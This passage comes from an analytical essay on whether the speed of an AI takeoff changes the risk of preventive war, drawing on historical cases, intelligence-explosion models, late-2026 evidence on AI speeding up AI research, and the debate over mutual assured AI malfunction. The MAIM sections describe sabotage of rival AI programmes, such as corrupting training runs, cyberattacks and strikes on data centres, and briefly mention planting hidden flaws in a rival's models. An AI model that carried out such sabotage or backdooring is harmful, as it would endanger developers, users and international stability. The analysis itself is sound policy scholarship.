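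The three-year window ended in a great-power war, as the worked model would lead one to expect. But German leaders also hoped that a war would help them against the growing socialist movement at home, and the war began with a dispute between Austria and Serbia. Kim and Morrow argue that big wars usually start this way, because no government begins a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their account, power shifts cause smaller wars, which grow when other powers join in. Catastrophe in the worked model similarly comes from a limited strike that escalates.

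Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 followed a faster shift. In September 1955 Egypt announced a large purchase of arms from Czechoslovakia, which would change the military balance once Egyptian forces learned to use them. Israeli leaders already believed that another war was inevitable, and they had failed to get comparable arms from France or the United States. Israel attacked thirteen months after the announcement, alongside Britain and France, which had their own reasons. Levy uses the case to show that a preventive motive may be necessary for a war without being the only necessary cause.

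Japan reacted even faster in 1941. The United States cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later. Japanese officers had been planning the raid since the beginning of the year, so the true lag was longer. In the worked model, a four-month lag would put the peak at a takeoff of about two years, and a thirteen-month lag would put it at just under four years. But both lags come from states that attacked, and states that reacted more slowly may never have done so.

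Quick, visible shifts in power do not always lead to an attack. Germany rearmed within a few years in the 1930s, and when it sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, Britain and France could still have stopped it by force. British leaders thought Germany's advantage would be temporary. They also feared that a preventive war would divide the public and leave Europe with an unstable settlement that few people saw as legitimate. Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy discusses, considers this fear an important and neglected reason for their restraint.

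The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the nearest historical parallel to a lead in superintelligence. The United States could foresee a shift that would expose its cities to nuclear attack, and it had four years to act, but it did not start a preventive war. President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States". NSC-68, an important government strategy paper of 1950, also said that many Americans would find the idea repugnant, according to Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*.

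The United States probably had reasons besides moral objections for not attacking. It had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army might have overrun Western Europe in response. American leaders also misjudged how much time they had. Their intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It therefore had the bomb before American leaders thought the matter urgent, as the reaction-lag argument would predict. But the United States kept a large nuclear advantage for years after the test and still did not attack, so the surprise cannot explain much of its restraint.

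Smaller states without nuclear weapons have fared differently. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had started operating. Israel had known about the reactor for years, so warning time was no obstacle, and Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to retaliate. Israel destroyed a Syrian facility in a similar strike in 2007. The United States debated a strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994 but did not carry one out. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, while the pace of the country's nuclear programme was not meaningfully different from that of the Iraqi and Syrian programmes.

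Levy writes that whether to launch such a strike depends on how the target would respond, how badly the strike would damage its programme, and how soon it could rebuild. A state that can recover within a few years may not be worth attacking. The strike on Osirak shows how hard this is to judge, because Iraq responded by putting far more effort into a secret uranium enrichment programme.

Fear of that programme's successor contributed to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States was in no danger of being overtaken by Iraq, and it spent months preparing openly for a war that its leaders expected to be short and cheap. The war cost more than they expected. Iraq no longer had an active nuclear weapons programme, so the shift that the war was supposed to prevent was not taking place, which makes the case hard to place on a curve relating risk to speed. It fits better as an example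 of a state attacking on suspicion, which is how Debs and Monteiro use it.

Iran's nuclear programme developed much more slowly. Levy was already writing in 2011 about Israeli leaders' debates over how to respond. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing Iran's main enrichment sites. By then Iran was reportedly within a week or two of being able to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, though building a usable weapon would have taken longer. An attack had also become less risky, because the year before Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon.

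The programme thus built up over more than twenty years, but its final step could have taken only weeks. Its rivals had plenty of time to prepare during the build-up and a strong reason to act before the final step. Krainin's model predicts this pattern when a declining side can see a jump coming.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in 2026. Iran's retaliation in 2026 extended to commercial data centres. A limited strike may therefore be only the first in a series of attacks, each of which could escalate.

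Across these cases, the losses a state expected from attacking are a better guide to whether it attacked than the speed of the power shift. States attacked over shifts that took about a year, about three years and more than twenty years, but held back over others that took four to six years. Except for Japan in 1941, the attackers mostly expected a quick victory or a weak response. No state has launched a preventive attack on the homeland of a major nuclear power, which is the case most relevant to a contest between the United States and China.

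### Could the record reveal a peak?

Even if risk does peak at middling speeds, this record might not show it. Suppose researchers could find twelve independent cases, divided equally into slow, middling and fast shifts, and the true chance of war was 60 percent for middling shifts and 30 percent for the others. The middling group would have the most wars only 57 percent of the time. If the true chance was 40 percent in every group, the middling group would still have the most wars 21 percent of the time. Seeing such a peak would therefore multiply the odds of the middle-speed claim over a flat curve by less than three. The real cases are neither independent nor evenly spread, so they would be weaker evidence than that.

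A bigger problem is that nearly all the economic shifts in these studies would count as slow takeoffs by Bostrom's standards. Lee's minimum of a 20 percent change in about a decade is roughly 2 percent a year. Risk may therefore rise with speed, as Fogg found, only up to a peak at speeds that no economy has reached. Nuclear programmes and arms sales produced more sudden changes, but even these left rivals months or years to act.

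Past cases also rarely let researchers separate the speed of a power shift from its size. A country that gains more power in ten years than another does in the same time has changed both faster and further. To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would need pairs of shifts that ended with the same gap between the rivals but took different lengths of time.

Finally, as Chadefaux points out, a power shift that never happens because the rising state holds back leaves no record. If rivals are most able and willing to attack at intermediate speeds, rising states have the most reason to hold back at those speeds. The shifts that went ahead would be the ones that looked safe, so the record would make intermediate speeds appear less dangerous than they are.

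The claim that very fast power shifts are less likely to cause war than intermediate ones is almost untested. A shift that ended before anyone could respond would be recorded as peace, and researchers would struggle to distinguish it from a shift that no rival wanted to fight over. The best candidate for such a fast shift is the Soviet acquisition of the atomic bomb in 1949, but American leaders had several reasons for restraint besides surprise.

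## How fast AI capability becomes national power

The historical evidence is about shifts in armies, economies and arsenals, but an AI takeoff is a change in what software can do. A country whose AI became vastly better overnight would still have the same ships, factories and officers. Its chance of winning a war would rise only as it put that AI to use, which could take much longer than the takeoff.

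### From better AI to a stronger country

A research advance has to pass through several steps before it changes the balance of power. The durations in this table are rough judgements.

| Step | How long it might take | What slows it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | Days to months for each new model | Experiments and training runs |
| Useful systems | Hours for a hacking tool, years for a whole ministry | Fitting AI into existing work |
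| Weapons and industry | Months for drones, a decade or more for submarines | Physical tests, materials, factories |
| Deployment | Days for software, years for equipment | Budgets, contracts, rates of production |
| Doctrine | Months in wartime, often decades in peacetime | Training and habit |

Doctrine, the way an army plans to fight, can matter more than the invention itself. Britain was the first to use tanks in battle, in 1916, but Germany used them far more effectively in 1940. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed national security leaders for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, and many of the leaders thought adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared AI to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut.

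Faster research alone may not bring a new weapon into service much sooner. Suppose the weapon needs five years of research, four of testing, and six of production and training. If AI speeds up only the research, by a factor of ten, the total falls from 15 years to 10.5. If AI also doubles the speed of the other steps, the total falls to 5.5 years.

Pruet and colleagues use undersea sensing, the technology for finding submarines, to show how badly military planning fits the pace of progress that AI could bring. If AI made the field advance ten times faster from 2030, it would make a century's progress by 2040, before the US Navy had deployed the last of the twelve submarines in its current building programme. But a navy could not use these discoveries to find submarines until it had built and deployed the new sensors.

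Other kinds of power need no new equipment, because a country can install a hacking tool or a better planning system on computers it already owns. Pruet and colleagues also describe how a small improvement in planning could have a sudden effect. Some military moves look attractive at first but fail several decisions later, as when an army reorganises its supply lines in a way that leaves it exposed. Once one side's AI can plan far enough ahead to set such traps and the other side's cannot foresee them, new operations suddenly become possible. So even a slow takeoff could abruptly shift some kinds of power.

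### What slow conversion does to the risk

In the worked model, slow conversion can make an attack possible by giving the declining side time to prepare. A country with a six-month reaction lag cannot respond to a power shift that lasts six months. But suppose the software takeoff lasts six months and the leader's chance of winning a war starts to rise only afterwards, over three years. The declining side can then prepare during the takeoff and be ready when the power shift begins, which raises the break-even cost from zero to 25 percent.

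A very fast software takeoff is therefore safe from attack only if national power shifts almost as fast, or if an attack would no longer help. The declining side might still have time to fight but be unable to undo the takeoff, because the leader could already have copied its models to many places or used them to strengthen its defences.

Leaders also have to believe that power will follow capability. Pruet and colleagues describe what they call "spiky AI", a case between gradual progress and a sudden decisive advantage, in which systems are extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and ordinary elsewhere. A rival would have to judge whether those few areas were enough to threaten it.

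### The software intelligence explosion

AI that does AI research could improve its own software without waiting for new chips. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, have modelled this possibility, which they call a software intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains the mathematics behind such models.

Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of computing power. The amount of AI research labour is then C × A, since twice as efficient a system can do twice as much work on the same machines. Efficiency improves at the rate:

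dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is positive, because good ideas become harder to find. If C stays fixed, progress speeds up when λ is greater than β, because the extra labour more than makes up for the harder problems, and slows down when λ is smaller.

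Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes three months. The next table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take with three invented pairs of values.

| λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 13% shorter | 17 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The same | 30 months |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 15% longer | 60 months |

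Nobody can measure λ and β precisely, yet modest differences in them make the difference between a takeoff of under a year and a half and one of five years.

Ord thinks models like this one leave out something important, the generation time, which is how long it takes to go round the feedback loop once. In the equation, progress feeds back into research continuously, and if λ is greater than β, efficiency reaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects that in reality, and Ord proves that with separate generations it could not happen even in theory unless the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough.

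Generation times range from seconds to decades. Improving the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model, can take seconds. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements if the rest stays the same. In the first row of the table, if every generation doubled efficiency but took at least two months to build, ten doublings would take 22 months instead of 17.

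Ord thinks progress might accelerate as machines replace human researchers, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. Even that could be dangerous, because if AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it further, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

He also shows that growth over a limited period can't reveal whether an explosion will follow. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, growth would be accelerating, but it might never become explosive in the strict sense. This matters for warning time, because even a rival with perfect information about the leader's recent progress could be badly wrong about the next year.

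These models describe efficiency, not intelligence. Ord treats them as a kind of lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But he notes that AI has improved most where a computer can check the answer, and that unlimited efficiency might not help much elsewhere. Many of the judgements that matter in war and diplomacy can't be checked by a computer.

### The case for slower change

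Ord thinks AI improving AI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. He also thinks AGI could easily be more than a decade away, according to a summary of his July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin.

Other sceptics doubt that better AI would quickly change the world outside the laboratory. Rendall and colleagues report that these sceptics think even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production and be adopted in everyday practice. Factories at first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power, and Pruet and colleagues suggest that organisations may be using AI in a similarly limited way. Pruet and colleagues also quote Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI could even slow science, because scientists may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it.

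On the other side, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI companies keep scaling up. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Both would be tenfold speed-ups, but a company's goal is weak evidence of what will happen. Pruet and colleagues also cite economic modelling by Epoch AI, a research group, in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years. That result assumes AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the biggest so far.

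The sceptics' argument is strongest for ships, aircraft and heavy industry, where AI cannot remove the need for physical tests and factories, and much weaker for hacking, intelligence and planning. It also draws mostly on peacetime examples, and governments can move faster when they are frightened. The United States, for example, built an atomic bomb within about three years of starting the Manhattan Project in 1942.

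### The evidence in late 2026

The best recent evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, a leading American AI company, and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

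The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion.

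The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply in response. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of reaching that speed by November 2026 below 4 percent. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

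Google DeepMind, another leading laboratory, has been less consistent. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International. AI's contribution may have grown within weeks, or he may have been using a looser definition of a speed-up.

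Most of this evidence concerns when a takeoff might start, and less of it concerns how long one would last. *AI 2027* described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the takeoff would last about 18 months. They later raised their 65 percent estimate to about 75 percent. A simple model by Forethought's Tom Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used in November, predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

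The group's forecasts are unstable. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the expected date of fully automated coding three to five years later than an earlier model had. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. The sharp revision came less than three months later. Updating a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but a government using these forecasts would have received very different advice within a year.

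### The gap between the United States and China

Whether a takeoff shifts power also depends on how close the rivals are when it begins. Good estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are scarce. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. He links the change to American moves in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from relying on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and the outputs of American models as training data. This is one commentator's estimate, so it should carry little weight.

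If AI progress became ten times faster in both countries, and China still reached each level of capability nine months after the United States, the United States would lead by what used to be seven and a half years of progress. China could close that gap through theft. Lifland and colleagues think it could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher developed in the near future, and perhaps the model itself.

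Computing power is harder to steal. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Comparing two sites does not give the ratio between the two countries' computing power, but chip production shows a similar gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

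This gap weakens the idea that theft would make a fast takeoff harmless. If two countries ran the same model, the one with ten times the computing power would have ten times as much AI labour. With λ at 0.6, as in the first row of the earlier table, that country would do AI research about four times as fast. So even if theft gave China AI of similar quality, China could still expect to fall behind in what that AI achieved.

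### A capability that appeared at short notice

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), their researchers found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

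*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) sets out the confusing order in which the public learned of this. On Monday of that week, Anthropic described a separate, theoretical attack on the newer standards, and independent cryptographers considered it impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and intercepts foreign ones, called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The companies did not give their own explanation until Saturday.

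A discovery like this removes most of the steps between capability and power. An intelligence agency with the method and enough computers can read a rival's messages without a new factory or doctrine. It could also read messages collected earlier. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Defenders usually need longer than attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move their systems to newer encryption standards, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

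Nothing in the statement suggests that the US government has used the weaknesses to spy on anyone, but other governments cannot be sure that it hasn't, and they know that the United States heard about them first. Their suspicion has a precedent, since British intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before academics published the idea. A government that could read its rivals' communications might also discover their preparations for an attack, while the rivals would be less sure of what it knew.

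This kind of advantage may not last. The companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, and the weaknesses will lose most of their value for new messages once everyone has switched standards. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can produce something of intelligence value quickly and privately, but much weaker evidence that it could shift power just as quickly in a lasting way.

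### Speed as a choice

All these estimates depend partly on what governments and companies decide. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they call for one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Ord lists possible restrictions on AI that improves AI, including a limit on how much capability may rise each month and compulsory pauses at certain levels of capability. He also suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

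The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it at the beginning of 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then.

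A domestic speed limit would also reassure China less than a treaty would. The government that imposed the limit could lift it, perhaps in secret, so the commitment problem would remain.

### The likely range

Few of these estimates support a takeoff of hours or days. If AI starts to drive its own progress soon, the more detailed forecasts suggest that software would go from fully automated research to superintelligence in roughly one to two years, a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. Most of the resulting shift in military power might take two to seven years, including the time to build, deploy and learn to use what the software makes possible. Much of that range falls within the most dangerous durations in the worked model, about sixteen months to just under five years.

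Confidence in this should be low. The time needed to turn software into military power is a guess based on ordinary procurement and a few wartime exceptions, and intelligence and cyber power could shift within months. If the sceptics are right, there will be no explosion in AI capability, and the shift in power could take decades.

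## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

A power shift lasting two to seven years would give the declining side time to attack. The best-known argument that it would attack is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

### The theory of mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state will sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeds, because the state's own survival is at stake. The rival could dominate every other state if it kept control of the superintelligence, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Since every state can foresee the sabotage, they argue, none will dare to make an open bid for dominance. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would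 reply in kind.

The worked model does not include the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI. This fear could lead a government to attack even if the balance of power were not shifting. A faster takeoff would probably strengthen it, because developers would have less time to test each system.

A state could escalate its attacks in steps, from covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis discusses this escalation in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and gives two reasons for doing it gradually. The target gets a chance to back down, and the attacker, who can't be sure how well the milder methods work, finds out whether it needs harsher ones.

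Escalating in steps takes time. Suppose a state needs two months to prepare each attack, carry it out and see what it achieved. It could try four kinds of attack in an eight-month takeoff, but only one in a three-month takeoff. With only one attempt, it might choose missiles over a cyberattack that could fail. So a faster takeoff might make an attack less likely, but more violent if it happened.

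Abecassis checks MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. There must be a red line that the rival cannot avoid crossing on its way to the forbidden goal. The state making the threat must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly, and must have the means and the will to carry out the threat. The damage must outweigh what the rival would gain, and the rival's leaders must respond to potential gains and losses. He thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions, and other critics have focused on the same points.

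### Knowing when to attack

A nuclear attack is a single event that the victim can usually see coming. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI development has no comparable event. If the United States moves towards superintelligence gradually, China has no obvious point at which to act. Even if China can see the data centres clearly, it might misjudge what the AI inside them could do to it.

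Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had already criticised the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which neither side could tell when the moment of danger had come, so each would watch the other with near paranoia and misperception would be very likely.

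Hendrycks replies by proposing a specific red line, such as thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement, which he calls an intelligence recursion. He thinks a recursion would probably take months, and that a rival could detect and disrupt it. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, he and Adam Khoja distinguish a recursion from today's research, in which AI only assists people. A comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article defends the paper and adds that states could adjust their red lines over time through official and unofficial talks.

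This is a clearer line than "destabilising AI projects", but outsiders would find it hard to tell when a laboratory had crossed it. Even METR, working with Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. A foreign intelligence service would have less information, and it would have to distinguish a laboratory where AI does nearly all the research from one where AI does all of it.

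Abecassis raises further difficulties in an essay for MIRI. AI tends to improve at many tasks at once, so a model built for ordinary programming may also be better at AI research. Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend a model's abilities considerably after training it. He also notes that others find it plausible that a recursion could move too quickly for anyone to identify and respond to. Even if it took months, a state that waited for it to start would have little margin for error.

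Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying on spies. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that the state cannot monitor without inspections, and it can get inspections only if the threat already works.

He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can see both, though a line there would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. A state that enforced it would attack before any takeoff began, so the speed of the takeoff would not protect the leader.

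A vague threshold for attack may still deter rivals. Delaney points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia behaves more cautiously than it would if nobody ever fired. An attacker can also show where its threshold is by starting with mild sabotage. These are good responses to the claim that MAIM needs a precise threshold, but they leave a risk of war, because states that discover each other's limits by testing them will sometimes go too far.

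Hendrycks's "months" is a claim about takeoff speed. MAIM requires a recursion slow enough for rivals to detect and fast enough to create a lead worth fighting over, which is the same intermediate speed that Delaney describes. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect the leader to hold back at these speeds, because it would know that an attack was coming. As in Debs and Monteiro's model, this works only if rivals can see enough of the leader's programme.

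### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr of RAND objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild data centres, move its training elsewhere, spread the computing over many places, or put it underground.

Cyberattacks have limits too. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI hardware varies in type and belongs to different operators, who could switch off the power before an attack spread far.

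In the war games that Abecassis describes in his essay for MIRI, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both programmes. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halt AI development in any game, though he admits that the sample is small.

The defence of MAIM is that frontier AI still needs enormous concentrations of computing power, which states can find and cripple. The comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article makes this claim about all current large-scale development, and suggests that states could agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stays true. The claim seems right for now. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of individual sites from satellite images, so the biggest targets are not well hidden. The agreement would be harder to secure, because governments would have to leave their most valuable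 industry exposed to attack on purpose.

Delaney argues that even if the leading state could protect its AI, doing so would take time and money, and China could use that time to catch up. China might also plant hidden flaws in American models, or claim that it had. If the United States could no longer trust its AI with military work, a decisive advantage would be harder to achieve.

An attacker may only need to delay its rival. In Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart, a six-month delay to the leader would wipe out its lead. The faster the takeoff, the more an attacker would gain from such a delay. In the comment defending MAIM, stealing a rival's model also counts as a kind of sabotage, since it too narrows the gap.

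A state that wanted to hold its rival back for longer would have to keep attacking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attack delays the rival by three months and has a 5 percent chance of starting a major war. A nine-month delay then takes three attacks, with a total risk of about 14 percent, and a three-year delay takes twelve, with a total risk of about 46 percent. Repeated sabotage that only partly works could therefore be more dangerous than a single decisive strike.

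Sabotage also changes the speed of the takeoff. In the worked model with a six-month reaction lag, a two-year takeoff is more dangerous than a one-year takeoff. Mutual sabotage that halved the pace of a one-year takeoff could therefore increase the danger, unless it also shrank the leader's final advantage.

### What the attacker would risk

Wildeford and Delaney think the attacks themselves might be easy to deter. They note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

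Missiles would be riskier still. According to Delaney, China apparently has no way to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear. American commanders might have to decide how to respond before they knew what the missiles carried. AI infrastructure is also closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, so the United States might see the strike as a larger attack than China intended.

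Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. From outside a data centre, training software that threatens the balance of power looks much like training software to sell as an office tool.

Covert sabotage and cyberattacks, the middle of the ladder, may not remain viable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better AI could improve monitoring and make covert sabotage infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack altogether. Both arguments imply that a rival would do better to attack early, before it lost its less drastic options.

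Some scholars of military strategy doubt that superintelligence could open a window for a disarming preventive strike. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the idea as an example of hype among technologists. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers absolute dominance. He also observes that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think a moment of defeat is coming. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

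If he is right, the motive for war is weak because the takeoff is slow and uneven, which fits the low-risk end of the worked model. But he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that a clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change those perceptions. The evidence from late 2026 that AI is speeding up AI research could also change them.

What states regard as acceptable also matters. Delaney writes that governments already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. To launch such strikes, China would have to rethink its foreign and military policy, perhaps quickly. He notes that ideas about what is acceptable can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

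Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 have already weakened this restraint, because a state has now treated commercial data centres as military targets. The parallel with MAIM is loose. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not trying to stop a rival's AI from growing stronger, and the data centres were outside the United States. The attacks make a strike on data centres easier to imagine during a war, but they are weak evidence that a state would start a war by striking them.

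### Delaney's estimate

Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three premises and estimates the probability of each. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60 percent chance that it would take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a third world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three premises hold.

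The 25 percent is the chance that American AI development slows by six months or more and the United States accepts it, not a forecast of war. The same numbers imply a higher chance of successful attacks, because the 25 percent leaves out cases where the United States refuses to back down.

| Outcome | Chance implied by Delaney's figures |
| --- | --- |
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 30% |
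| China expects it, but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The probability of attacks that cause the delay is therefore about 42 percent. Cyberattacks alone could cause it, and attacks that cause a shorter delay aren't counted. Most of the danger of a major war is probably in the last row, but even there the United States might move its AI underground instead of retaliating. If a third of the cases in that row became catastrophic wars, the total chance of a catastrophic war by this route would be under 6 percent.

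Delaney expects the United States to back down because its public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and because China would probably offer to limit its own AI in return. But concessions might look weak, and American leaders might think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to little.

He gives one set of figures for all takeoff speeds, but his arguments suggest how they would change. In a slow takeoff, China might keep up by copying or stealing American models, and so have less to fear and less reason to attack. In a very fast one, it might notice too late or fail to change its policy in time. Suppose that at either extreme the first premise had a 40 percent chance of holding instead of 70, and the second 40 instead of 60. These moderate drops would cut the chance of attacks that caused the delay from 42 percent to 16, leaving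 a pronounced peak at intermediate speeds.

The third premise could narrow the difference between speeds again. A fast takeoff leaves little time to escalate gradually or negotiate, so the United States might be less likely to back down. If it had a 30 percent chance of backing down in a very fast takeoff, the chance of the most dangerous outcome, an attack that it refused to accept, would be about 11 percent, compared with 17 percent at middling speeds. On these assumptions, attacks are more than two and a half times as likely at middling speeds, but the most dangerous outcome is only about one and a half times as likely.

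### Does expected speed raise the risk steadily?

Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash's RAND study of AGI and preventive war uses four variables. The effects of speed in the table below are inferences from the arguments so far.

| Variable in the RAND study | What a faster takeoff would probably do |
| --- | --- |
| The expected shift in the balance of power | Raise the pressure to attack, by making the shift larger or more sudden |
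| How effective preventive action would be | Lower the pressure, by leaving less time to act |
| What preventive action would cost | Lower the pressure, by ruling out slower and milder methods |
| Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable | Perhaps raise the pressure, by leaving less time for reassurance |

Burdette and Demelash find that the pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect rapid change and lasting first-mover gains. This finding depends partly on how quickly AI would spread through the economy and the armed forces. According to Clark's summary, leaders may feel they still have time to catch up if AI spreads slowly, but may not if it improves itself and changes the military balance very quickly.

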